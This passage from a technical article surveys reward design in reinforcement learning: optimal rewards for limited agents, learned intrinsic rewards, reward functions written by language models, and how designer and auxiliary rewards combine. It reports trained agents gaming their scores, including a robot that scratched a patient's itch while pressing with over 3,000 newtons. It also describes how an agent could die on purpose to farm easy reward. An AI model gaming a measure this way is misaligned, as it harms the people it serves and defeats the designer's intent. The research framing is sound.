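| Best reward available | Type D | Type E | Type F |

The agent's limits are usually computational, such as how far ahead it has time to plan. Without limits, the designer can choose any rule that turns histories into actions, however much computation it takes.

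Sorg and colleagues judge all six by the designer's objective. If ≤ means "does no better than", then

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E

Each step to the right or down in the table gives the designer more options and removes none, so the best option can't get worse. We can't use this reasoning to rank B against D, or C against D or E.

Suppose that, on the plain ring, the designer usually builds agents that look one step ahead but could build ones that look two steps ahead. With the lap reward alone, type A has a fitness of 0.143. Type B looks two steps ahead, so it also walks straight on from the third square, and its average lap takes 6 steps, for a fitness of 0.167. Types D and E can use the count-based bonus and reach 0.25, as do types C and F. Here, changing the reward raises fitness more than adding a step of planning does.

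The central conjecture of Sorg and colleagues is that type E does strictly better than type B in many environments, meaning that a well-chosen reward makes up for some of the performance the agent loses because of its limits.

### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

An agent without limits does not need a reward different from the designer's. The behaviour of the best type F agent, whatever its reward, is a rule that turns histories into actions. The designer of a type C agent can choose any such rule, including this one, while the agent nominally keeps the designer's reward. Type C therefore does at least as well as type F, and since the reverse also holds, the two do equally well.

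This result also supplies a missing step in the ordering. Sorg and colleagues' central conjecture is B < E ≤ C, but the table alone shows only that E ≤ F, and getting from there to E ≤ C depends on F and C being equal.

However, their paper conjectures that there is no difference between types E and F, on the grounds that an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's return, so there is no need to break the confound. Type E is limited, and the unlimited agent with the designer's reward is type C, so the "E" looks like a slip for "C".

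Sorg's thesis supports this reading. Its third chapter repeats the table without the column for the designer's usual settings and reletters the remaining four types. Sorg then says it follows from the definitions that the two unlimited types, C and F in the paper, perform equally well.

The printed version is also false as a general claim. An agent that looks zero steps ahead acts at random whatever its reward, so no reward can help it. If the designer is limited to such agents, types A, B, D and E all walk half of the time and have a fitness of 0.125 on the ring, while types C and F have 0.25.

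Sorg and colleagues infer that rewards have less opportunity to help as the range of feasible agents grows. On the ring, though, the benefit rises and then falls as the agent looks further ahead. Adding the count-based bonus to an agent that looks one step ahead raises its fitness by 0.107. The most that any reward could add is 0 for an agent that looks zero steps ahead, 0.083 for two steps, 0.05 for three and 0 for four. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest at some intermediate level of limitation in general.

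The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about human preferences in 2006. They held that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by trying to have as many descendants as possible. People who lack this understanding benefit from valuing intermediate things such as food and sex. In Sorg's account of their view, people are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal, so they stay afraid of a snake even after learning that it is harmless.

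### "Never worse" by definition

In 2010, Singh and colleagues pointed out that an agent with the optimal reward never does worse, in expected fitness, than the same agent with the fitness-based reward. This follows directly from the definition, because the optimal reward is the best member of the set R_A, which includes the fitness-based reward.

The same guarantee holds for other design choices, so it is not specific to rewards. For example, the best step size is never worse than the usual one, as long as the usual one is among the options. The gain can also be zero, as it is for an unlimited agent. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents gain anything worthwhile.

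The guarantee also applies only to the average over environments. If ten environments are equally likely, a new reward that raises fitness by 0.1 in nine of them and lowers it by 0.5 in the other is better on average, but a designer whose agent ends up in that last environment would have done better to keep the original reward.

The guarantee holds only if the search succeeds. A designer who tests thousands of rewards in a few short lifetimes each may pick one that did well by luck. Sorg guarded against this in experiments on planning depth by choosing the rewards in runs of 10,000 steps and then retesting the winners for 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

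A fair comparison also needs the right version of the designer's reward. Suppose the reward in the ring is 0.9 for a lap and −0.1 for every other step, instead of 1 and 0. Every policy's average reward per step falls by 0.1, so their ranking stays the same. But if the entries in a Q-learning table start at 0, actions that the agent has tried without success now have lower values than untried ones, so it explores more. A designer who compares a new reward only with the original version might credit the new goals with a gain that a different encoding of the old goals would also have produced. In one set of experiments, Sorg therefore searched for the best constant to add to the designer's reward and used the result as the baseline.

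Singh and colleagues respond to the point about imperfect searches by saying that none of their arguments depend on finding the true optimum. They care about rewards that do better than others, and finding one that beats the fitness-based reward is enough to show that the fitness-based reward isn't the best. This is a fair answer, but it replaces a guarantee with a claim that needs evidence in each case.

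Sorg acknowledges that his thesis shows a benefit from optimising the reward only "if one ignores the expense of finding the solution". He leaves for future work a comparison with using the same computation on the agent itself or on its other settings. Bratman and colleagues later described results of this kind as "weak mitigation", because they show only that helpful reward functions exist.

For animals, evolution has already done the search for a good reward function over many generations. Singh and colleagues see the amount of searching they needed as support for the idea that evolution plays an essential part in making reinforcement learning useful to animals. A human designer has to run the search or guess. Singh and colleagues still recommend that designers who guess follow Sutton and Barto's advice not to use the reward to tell the agent how to do the task.

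The search can be done with less computation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the experience it gathers. According to Sorg's thesis, the added computation grows only in proportion to the number of reward parameters. He therefore hoped that a full comparison of the computation required would favour reward design, but he had not made that comparison.

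The reward function can also take a lot of computation. For any policy π, Sorg defines a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action that π prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. An agent that looks one step ahead will then follow π exactly, even if π is the best possible policy and takes enormous computation to work out. The agent still looks limited, but the designer has moved the hard computation into the reward. If R_A includes such rewards without counting the computation they require, almost any agent can perform like an unlimited one, and searching for a reward amounts to searching for a policy. A claim that a reward compensates for an agent's limits is therefore convincing only if the reward takes little computation. The count-based bonus on the ring meets this condition, since it needs only four counters.

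A designer could instead search directly for the best program that the computer can run, without giving the agent a reward. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the best limited agent this way in 1995, and Sorg concedes that it will perform at least as well as one built around a reward. His case for rewards is partly practical. An agent with a reward works out its behaviour from what it learns about its surroundings, so the same reward can produce suitable behaviour in different environments, while a fixed policy would not adjust. He offers this as a conjecture with some support from his experiments.

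### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues also base their view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree on the optimal reward problem. The outer search chooses rewards only by their effect on fitness and has no separate procedure for intrinsic ones. If rewarding play raises expected fitness, the optimal reward function will reward play for the same reason it rewards eating. People call a reward extrinsic when its connection with fitness is close and intrinsic when it is remote.

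Even the rewards at the extrinsic end are indirect. Singh and colleagues note that sex is more closely connected to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. They add that, strictly speaking, one could call all primary rewards intrinsic, since an animal never receives a reward for fitness itself.

The continuum explains why no one has found a clean dividing line, but it is hard to say where a given reward falls on it. In a 2009 simulation by Singh and colleagues, drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and the best reward function they found penalised thirst. They called this reward extrinsic. In the world with the boxes, they called the reward for opening a box intrinsic, although an agent that opens a box containing food can eat on the next step, while an agent that drinks still has to walk to the food. If directness is measured by the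 number of steps before eating, the labels are the wrong way round. They make more sense in a version of the boxes world where there is no food for the first half of the agent's life, so that opening boxes leads to eating only much later. But then the same action is more or less intrinsic depending on when food appears, and Singh and colleagues do not supply the measure of directness that their theory needs.

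The continuum also suits animals better than machines. A designer can reward an agent directly for what the designer wants, such as a lap of the ring, and everything else in the agent's reward is then auxiliary. That boundary is sharp even though the auxiliary rewards range from fairly direct, such as a bonus for reaching the fourth square, to remote, such as a bonus for any unfamiliar observation. To determine whether a particular bonus belongs in the agent's reward, the designer has to test its effect on F, because its place on the continuum is not enough to tell.

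## Do agents serve a designer better with goals that are not the designer's?

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues studied this question in small simulated worlds, where they could score thousands of reward functions by a known measure of fitness. They gave each agent a weakness, such as a short life or a faulty model of its surroundings, and searched for a reward function that made up for it. Later researchers trained the reward function instead of searching for it, and more recently researchers have had language models write it as code.

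### Practising before there is food

The box world in the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues is a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls and a box in two of its four corners. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half open for one step and then opens fully, and any food in it escapes, so the agent has to eat on the step after it opens the box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and satiates it for one step; it is hungry the rest of the time.

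The agent used Q-learning. Its reward could depend on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, but not on location, so it could not be rewarded for moving closer to a box. For each of the 54,000 candidate rewards, the researchers tried several step sizes and exploration rates and kept the best result, so they tuned the fitness-based rewards as thoroughly as the others.

In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best rewards were as follows:

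| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
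| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward can distinguish only between satiated and hungry states. The best rewards also favour the moment after the agent opens a box. When food is available throughout, the reward for that moment is 0.1 or 0.2. When food is available only in the second half, the reward is −0.01, but it is −0.05 for every other hungry state, so the agent still does better by opening boxes.

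This helps because the agent learns to reach and open the boxes before the food arrives. Under the fitness-based reward, every step of the first half gives a reward of −0.01 whatever the agent does. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, every action is then worth −1 in the long run, so the agent has no reason to learn the way to the boxes. Under the best reward, it can reduce its penalties only by going to a box and opening it. By step 10,001 it has had plenty of practice at this and only has to learn to eat.

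The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. This is better than waiting at one box because, on average, an open box takes 10 steps to close and walking to the other box takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents didn't take the time to eat. The size of the reward for opening boxes therefore mattered as well as its presence.

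In both conditions, the best reward produced more lifetime fitness than the best fitness-based reward, averaged over 200 sampled environments. It beat the simplest fitness-based reward, which gives 0 for hunger, by a large margin. Part of that margin can be gained without new goals, by adding a small penalty for hunger that makes a Q-learning agent explore more. Singh and colleagues accept that the simplest reward would be enough for this agent to learn the best policy if it lived long enough in an unchanging world, so the benefit here is faster learning in a short life.

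### Looking for worms with a faulty model

A longer life does not help in the second experiment by Singh and colleagues. The world is a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square.

This agent learns a model of the world by counting what has followed each action, then uses the model to plan any number of steps ahead. Its weakness is that it treats its current observation as the complete state, so it can't take into account that it has just looked in a corridor and found nothing.

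With the fitness-based reward, the agent usually gets stuck. Until it has eaten, all its plans are worth 0 and it wanders at random. Once it has eaten a worm in one corridor, its model includes some chance of finding food there, and it knows of no food anywhere else, so it can keep stepping away from the end of that corridor and coming back. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of a worm, but never to 0. The next worm stays in another corridor until the agent eats it, so no worm reappears in the first.

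Over 10,000 steps, agents with the fitness-based reward ate 1.09 worms on average, which fits this account. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5, and agents with the best reward ate 408.7.

The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the recency bonus a weight of 0.989. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action. An agent that steps back and forth repeats each action every two steps, so its bonus is 0.5, while an action it last took 20 steps ago has a bonus of 0.95. After weighting, the difference is about 0.45 per step, three times the reward for eating a worm, so the agent leaves the corridor and searches the others in turn. It still needs the reward for eating, because otherwise it would treat eating a worm like any other action it had not taken recently.

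The bonus has to last for the agent's whole life. Exploration bonuses usually fade as the agent learns, but here the worm keeps moving and the model stays wrong. The bonus also has to change which plan is best according to the model, because the original best plan traps the agent.

The fitness-based agent is a very weak baseline, since even random movement did more than 50 times better. Random movement is a fairer baseline, and the agent with the best reward did almost seven times better than that.

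Sorg and colleagues ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps and reported worms per step. Random movement averaged 0.0060 and the best reward 0.0745. They added an agent without the weakness, which remembered the corridors it had checked since its last meal and used this in planning. It averaged 0.1153, so the bonus achieved about 65% of what a suitable model and planner could. These figures aren't comparable with those for 10,000 steps, where agents with the same weights averaged only about 0.041 worms per step, perhaps partly because learning took up more of their lives.

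### Which weaknesses can a reward make up for?

Sorg and colleagues also varied the size of the weakness. They let the agent see the worm at all times but limited how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. The agent never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead to find a worm. For each planning depth, they searched for the best combination of eating and recency.

At depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward, and at depths 8 and 9 the designer's reward alone produced the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal because it gave an agent that saw no worm within its planning range a reason to search systematically. At some depths, adding the bonus helped as much as letting the agent plan two steps further.

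Agents with other weaknesses needed different rewards. In the dark-room world, worms appear in the two right-hand corners, and the shortest route between them passes through a dark room two squares long. The agent's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. With the designer's reward, the agent repeatedly entered the room and left by the side it had entered, because its model assigned some chance to coming out on the other side.

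The best reward included a penalty for being where the model had been wrong, whereas a curiosity bonus rewards prediction errors. The penalty measured error in a way that would tend to cancel out ordinary random slips. The reward also included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which kept the agent from avoiding the whole world before it had learned a model. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the designer's reward and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room.

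The researchers then put the same agent in another world that its model could not represent correctly, where a fan blew it away from the worm. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 worms per step in this world, close to the 0.0806 from a reward tuned for the fan. The fan reward did as well in the dark room as the reward tuned there. Rounding the reward weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made little difference in either world. The rewards transferred between the two worlds, but the agent and its weakness were nearly the same in both.

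Sorg and colleagues had built all these worlds themselves and chosen bonuses they expected to offset each weakness. Their fifth experiment instead used a standard test, the acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip above a line by applying torque at the elbow. The agent was a Q-learner that divided each dimension of the arm's state into a limited number of bins. The usual reward is −1 per step until the tip reaches the line. The best reward was approximately −0.1 plus the height of the tip, and it reduced the total time needed for 50 attempts at every resolution except the coarsest. At many resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing the number of bins. Because rewarding height relies on knowledge of this particular task, the result supports giving agents auxiliary rewards but provides little evidence about curiosity or novelty.

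### Learning the reward

Exhaustive search works only for small problems. Researchers had already used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and recombine the best candidates, to find good rewards with less searching. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues introduced a gradient method called policy gradient for reward design, which improves the reward during a single agent's lifetime. A planning agent turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so one can treat the numbers that define the reward as settings of the policy. If θ stands for these numbers, μ for the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions and U for the designer's average reward, then

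dU/dθ = dU/dμ × dμ/dθ

The first factor is how much the designer gains from a small change in behaviour, which the agent estimates from experience. The second is how much a small change in the reward alters the agent's behaviour, which the algorithm calculates by following the change through the planning procedure. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, so a small change in the reward produces a small change in behaviour.

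A one-step planner on the ring of four squares has a small weight on its count-based bonus. Raising the weight makes the planner more likely to step forward, and stepping forward produces more laps. Both factors are positive, so the algorithm raises the weight.

In the foraging world with visible worms, adjusting the reward during the agent's life improved results at planning depths below 6. A depth of 6 was enough to find the food in this version. When the reward was a table with a separate entry for every observation and action, agents reached the best possible behaviour at every depth. A reward based on recency has far fewer numbers to learn, and agents with it reached the best behaviour sooner at depths 3 to 5 but never reached it at lower depths.

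A reward table can even compensate for a bad model. An agent whose model left out the walls between corridors still learned to behave optimally, although this took more than ten times as long. The agent that did not plan at all learned fastest. With a reward this flexible, the agent is in effect learning a policy through its reward, and planning with the wrong model slows that learning.

This method applies only to agents that plan with a model. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. Their agent has two neural networks, one for the policy, with weights θ, and one for the intrinsic reward, with weights η. One round of learning works as follows:

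1. The agent plays through some experience with its current policy.
2. It changes the policy so as to increase the return on the composite reward. This gives new policy weights, θ′ = θ + α∇J_composite(θ), where ∇J is the direction in which the return rises fastest.
3. The algorithm estimates how the designer's return alone would respond to small changes in θ′.
4. It works out how θ′ would have differed if η had been slightly different. Only the intrinsic part of the composite return depends on η, so the designer's reward drops out of this calculation.
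5. It multiplies the results of steps 3 and 4 and moves η in the direction that raises the designer's return.

Step 3 should use fresh experience from the new policy, but to save time, the algorithm reuses the old experience and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old policy was.

Suppose η is a bonus for each step forward on the ring. A higher η would have made the updated policy walk more, and walking produces laps, so the algorithm raises η. If η is instead a bonus for watching the television, a higher η would have led to less walking, so the algorithm lowers it.

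Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. It improved on a standard learning algorithm, A2C, in every game, and by more than 10% in nine of them. This comparison favours the new method because the researchers tuned the weight on the intrinsic reward for each game and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its default settings. Adding a constant bonus for staying alive gave a stronger baseline, which beat the new method in two games.

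They did no such task-by-task tuning with five simulated robots, which received the designer's reward only once every 20 steps. Learned intrinsic rewards clearly helped four robots and hurt the fifth. The researchers then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone and used the designer's reward only to train the reward network. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse, and one did better. So in most cases, a learned reward could replace the designer's reward in training the policy.

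The method can miss useful behaviour that exhaustive search would find. In the boxes world with no food for the first 10,000 steps, the designer's return is 0 throughout that period, whatever the agent does. Step 3 then gives no direction in which to change η, so the agent can't discover during the first half of its life that opening boxes will be useful later. Singh and colleagues could discover this because they compared complete lifetimes.

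Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, simplified the calculation. They build the intrinsic reward from countable events, such as eating or picking up a weapon, and adjust the value of each event so that the intrinsic reward and the designer's reward push the policy in the same direction. They report faster learning than several earlier methods, including on a version of the hungry-thirsty task that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2009. But their method also compares the rewards by their immediate effect on the policy, so it would have no guidance during a long period without the designer's reward.

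### Reward code from language models

A designer can also ask a language model to propose rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, the researchers' software trained an agent with each one, and GPT-4 revised the best of them after seeing the results. GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on all the tasks in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 in another. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards, including some that performed much better than the human ones.

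*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which the task was to make a robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, built from terms for actions such as reaching and pressing, and a separate agent trained on each reward for a million steps. The agent with the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the agent with the worst never succeeded. The model then received the best reward's code, along with statistics on how its terms had changed during training, and wrote a new version.

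This is the optimal reward problem with a different outer search. The candidate reward functions are programs, the agent is a standard learning algorithm, and the task score is the fitness. The search uses the language model's knowledge of programming and the task instead of trying thousands of candidates.

Many methods have followed. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one. RF-Agent (2025) explores a tree of revisions. CARD (2025) rejects a reward before training if it ranks failed attempts above successful ones. RDA (2026) replaces the task score with an image-interpreting model that judges whether the agent has completed the task.

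*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods with equal amounts of training on four sets of simulated tasks. REvolve did best on three sets and came behind RDA on the fourth, but there were few clear differences among the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. These included keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version, and summarising the feedback for the language model.

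They then tried 24 configurations based on RDA and arrived at a method that adds five simple choices to it. Its two versions, one with the task score and one without, took first and second place across 21 tasks. Later revisions of a reward helped less, probably because most reward programs are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

A high score did not always mean that the agent had served the designer well. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons (0.78), but much less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Of 67 humanoid agents trained to walk or crawl, nine scored above 75%, and the raters judged the behaviour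 of all nine unnatural. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, and both helped write it. But the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A search for rewards can improve only the measure the designer gives it, and any gap between that measure and what the designer wants matters more as the search improves.

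### Does a reward work with another algorithm?

Most designers still adjust rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight publications whose authors described how they designed the reward, they revised it by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. A reward chosen this way may suit only that algorithm.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested this in the hungry-thirsty world, where the agent has to drink before it can eat and is scored only on the time it spends without hunger. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by this score. They then changed the discount factor or the step size and ranked the rewards again.

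They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on which reward was better in about 54% of pairs, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The other changes to the settings gave correlations from 0.04 to 0.12.

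Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards written by experts with Q-learning and three deep-learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

Each of these scores is an average of only ten runs, and chance variation lowers rank correlations even if the true rankings agree. Picking out the most extreme cases also exaggerates the differences. When the researchers reran the DDQN and A2C comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was smaller but still large and statistically significant, so how well some rewards work does depend on the algorithm.

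They also found that the designer's own reward, which is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, was the best of the 107 rewards with both PPO and A2C. It was not the best for DDQN or for Q-learning with the same settings, so whether agents need different goals can depend on the algorithm even when the task stays the same.

Experts seem to change the designer's reward without evidence that a different one is needed. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the designer's reward, but 97% of the participants changed it. The final rewards of 53% failed to express the task in at least some layouts of the world. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easier layouts,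 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

Many of the mistakes came from rating how good each state was without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink for ever.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats another in the setting where the designer chose it but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Such a reward can distort research, because if someone tunes it with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another, the first has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Overfitting is less of a problem for a designer who will only ever use one algorithm. The recency bonus in the foraging world was useful because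 it offset the faults of one particular agent, and an agent that remembered where it had looked would not need it.

Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues (2023) recommend evaluating a reward independently of the algorithm that will maximise it, and they offer eight checks for doing so. This advice makes sense for the designer's objective, which should rank behaviour the same way whatever agent produces it. It need not conflict with the optimal reward problem, in which the best reward depends on the agent, because an auxiliary reward is there to help a particular agent. A designer who changes the learning algorithm, or even its discount factor, has to test the auxiliary reward again.

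## Can the designer's reward and an auxiliary reward be added into one number?

Using a composite reward assumes that the designer's goal is itself a reward, meaning a number for each step that can be added up over time. The optimal reward problem does not need this assumption, because its fitness function scores an agent's whole lifetime.

### Is every goal a reward?

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the two rewards can be added into one number. The hypothesis equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

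They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
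- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If the designer's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function, u, such that the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The designer can then set the agent's reward at each step to the change in utility that the step brings. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, which may be more than the agent or the designer can store.

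A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on what A and B are. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ give

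u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount is therefore part of the goal, as much as the reward is.

The simple goal of walking the ring of four squares exactly once fails the fifth condition. Walking a lap is better than standing still, but if the agent has just completed a lap, standing still is better than walking another. Adding the same lap to the start of both histories reverses the preference, and no discount between 0 and 1 can do that. So no reward that depends only on the agent's square and action can express this goal.

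A reward that also depends on a lap counter can express it, even if the agent cannot see the counter. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing subjective goals, which are the agent's own, from objective goals, which a designer holds for a separate agent. The agent must be able to compute the reward for a subjective goal from what it observes. With an objective goal, the five conditions apply to what the designer observes, and the designer passes the reward to the agent. The agent may still find the task hard to learn, because the same step from the same square earns a reward on the first lap and a penalty on the second.

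### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can influence an agent, Bob, only by choosing his reward function. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that such tasks exist for each type of definition.

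One of their examples works as follows in a world with two rooms. Bob moves back and forth between the rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press different colours in the two rooms and does not mind which goes where. If L and R stand for the rewards in the left and right rooms, Bob's four policies earn the following on each round trip:

| Left room | Right room | Acceptable to Alice? | Reward per round trip |
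|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | L(red) + R(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | L(blue) + R(red) |
| Red | Red | No | L(red) + R(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | L(blue) + R(blue) |

The two acceptable policies together earn the sum of all four rewards, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the right-hand rewards by the same factor in every row.

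Alice could instead give Bob a reward of 1 for pressing a button of a different colour from the last one. This works, but the reward now depends on the previous step. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, because which button is better depends on what Bob has already pressed. If the state includes the last colour, the reward is Markov again.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This could affect a designer who has to choose one reward for a range of environments,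 as in the optimal reward problem.

The tasks designers usually set are not much like a random set of policies, though. Most work on auxiliary rewards starts from a game score or a distance covered, which is already a reward. For these tasks, the difficulty is in adding the second reward.

### Two value functions for two rewards

If the two rewards have the same discount factor, the composite return is the designer's return plus β times the auxiliary return, and one value function can estimate the total. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) estimate the two returns with separate value functions and add the estimates.

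The first concerns what happens when a game ends. If a player's curiosity bonus stopped for good at "game over", she might never risk a difficult jump towards a room she has never seen, because failing would end her chance to discover anything more. In fact she can explore again in the next game, so Burda and colleagues let the bonus carry over from one game to the next. They count the game score only within each game, because otherwise an agent might collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

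Separate value functions also allow separate discount factors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 74% with 0.999. Raising the discount factor for the designer's reward to 0.999 while leaving the bonus at 0.99 greatly improved the agent's score, but raising both to 0.999 made it worse. One possible reason is that a novelty bonus shrinks as the agent learns, so estimates of distant bonuses soon become outdated. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these results came from five runs. Burda and colleagues got very different scores when they later repeated their best setting with ten runs and newer code.

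Using two value functions helped because it allowed the two rewards to be treated differently. When both returns stopped at the end of the game and shared a discount factor, a single value function did slightly better. With a weight of 2 on the game score and 1 on the bonus, the full method averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Researchers still keep the two rewards apart. *Adventurer* (2025), for example, estimates separately how much each action adds to the task return and to the bonus, and judges the trained policy by the task return alone.

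### A choice that reverses

If the two rewards have different discount factors, the agent's preference between two options can reverse as the choice gets closer. Suppose the designer's reward has a discount factor of 0.99 and the auxiliary reward 0.9, with β = 1. At step 10, the agent will have to choose between 1 unit of designer reward and 2 units of auxiliary reward. The table shows each option's value to the agent as step 10 approaches.

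| Time of evaluation | 1 designer unit | 2 auxiliary units | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.904 | 0.697 | Designer |
| Step 2 | 0.923 | 0.861 | Designer |
| Step 3 | 0.932 | 0.957 | Auxiliary |
| Step 10 | 1 | 2 | Auxiliary |

At step 0, the best plan is to take the designer's unit. By step 3 the ranking has reversed, although the agent has learned nothing and the options are the same. If both rewards had the same discount factor, the auxiliary units would be worth twice as much throughout.

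Changing the weight does not solve the problem. With β = 0.4, the 2 auxiliary units count for only 0.8 at step 10, so the agent keeps its plan. But the same reversal occurs if the agent chooses between 1 designer unit and 3 auxiliary units. Burda and colleagues' discount factors are closer together, so the reversal takes more steps. If the bonus is worth twice the designer's reward after weighting, their agent ranks the designer's reward higher from 77 or more steps away and the bonus higher from any closer.

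An agent that foresees its own reversal may give up some designer reward to prevent it. Suppose that at step 0 it can take another route, with no auxiliary reward and only 0.9 designer units at step 10. This route is worth 0.814 at step 0. The original route is worth only 0.697, because the agent will take the auxiliary units when it gets there. The agent therefore chooses the new route, although the original one offers a full designer unit at step 10.

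### Why fixed weights cannot help

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play brings 0.5 units with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 units with a discount factor of 0.9. The total value of each plan is as follows:

| Plan | Value today |
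|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
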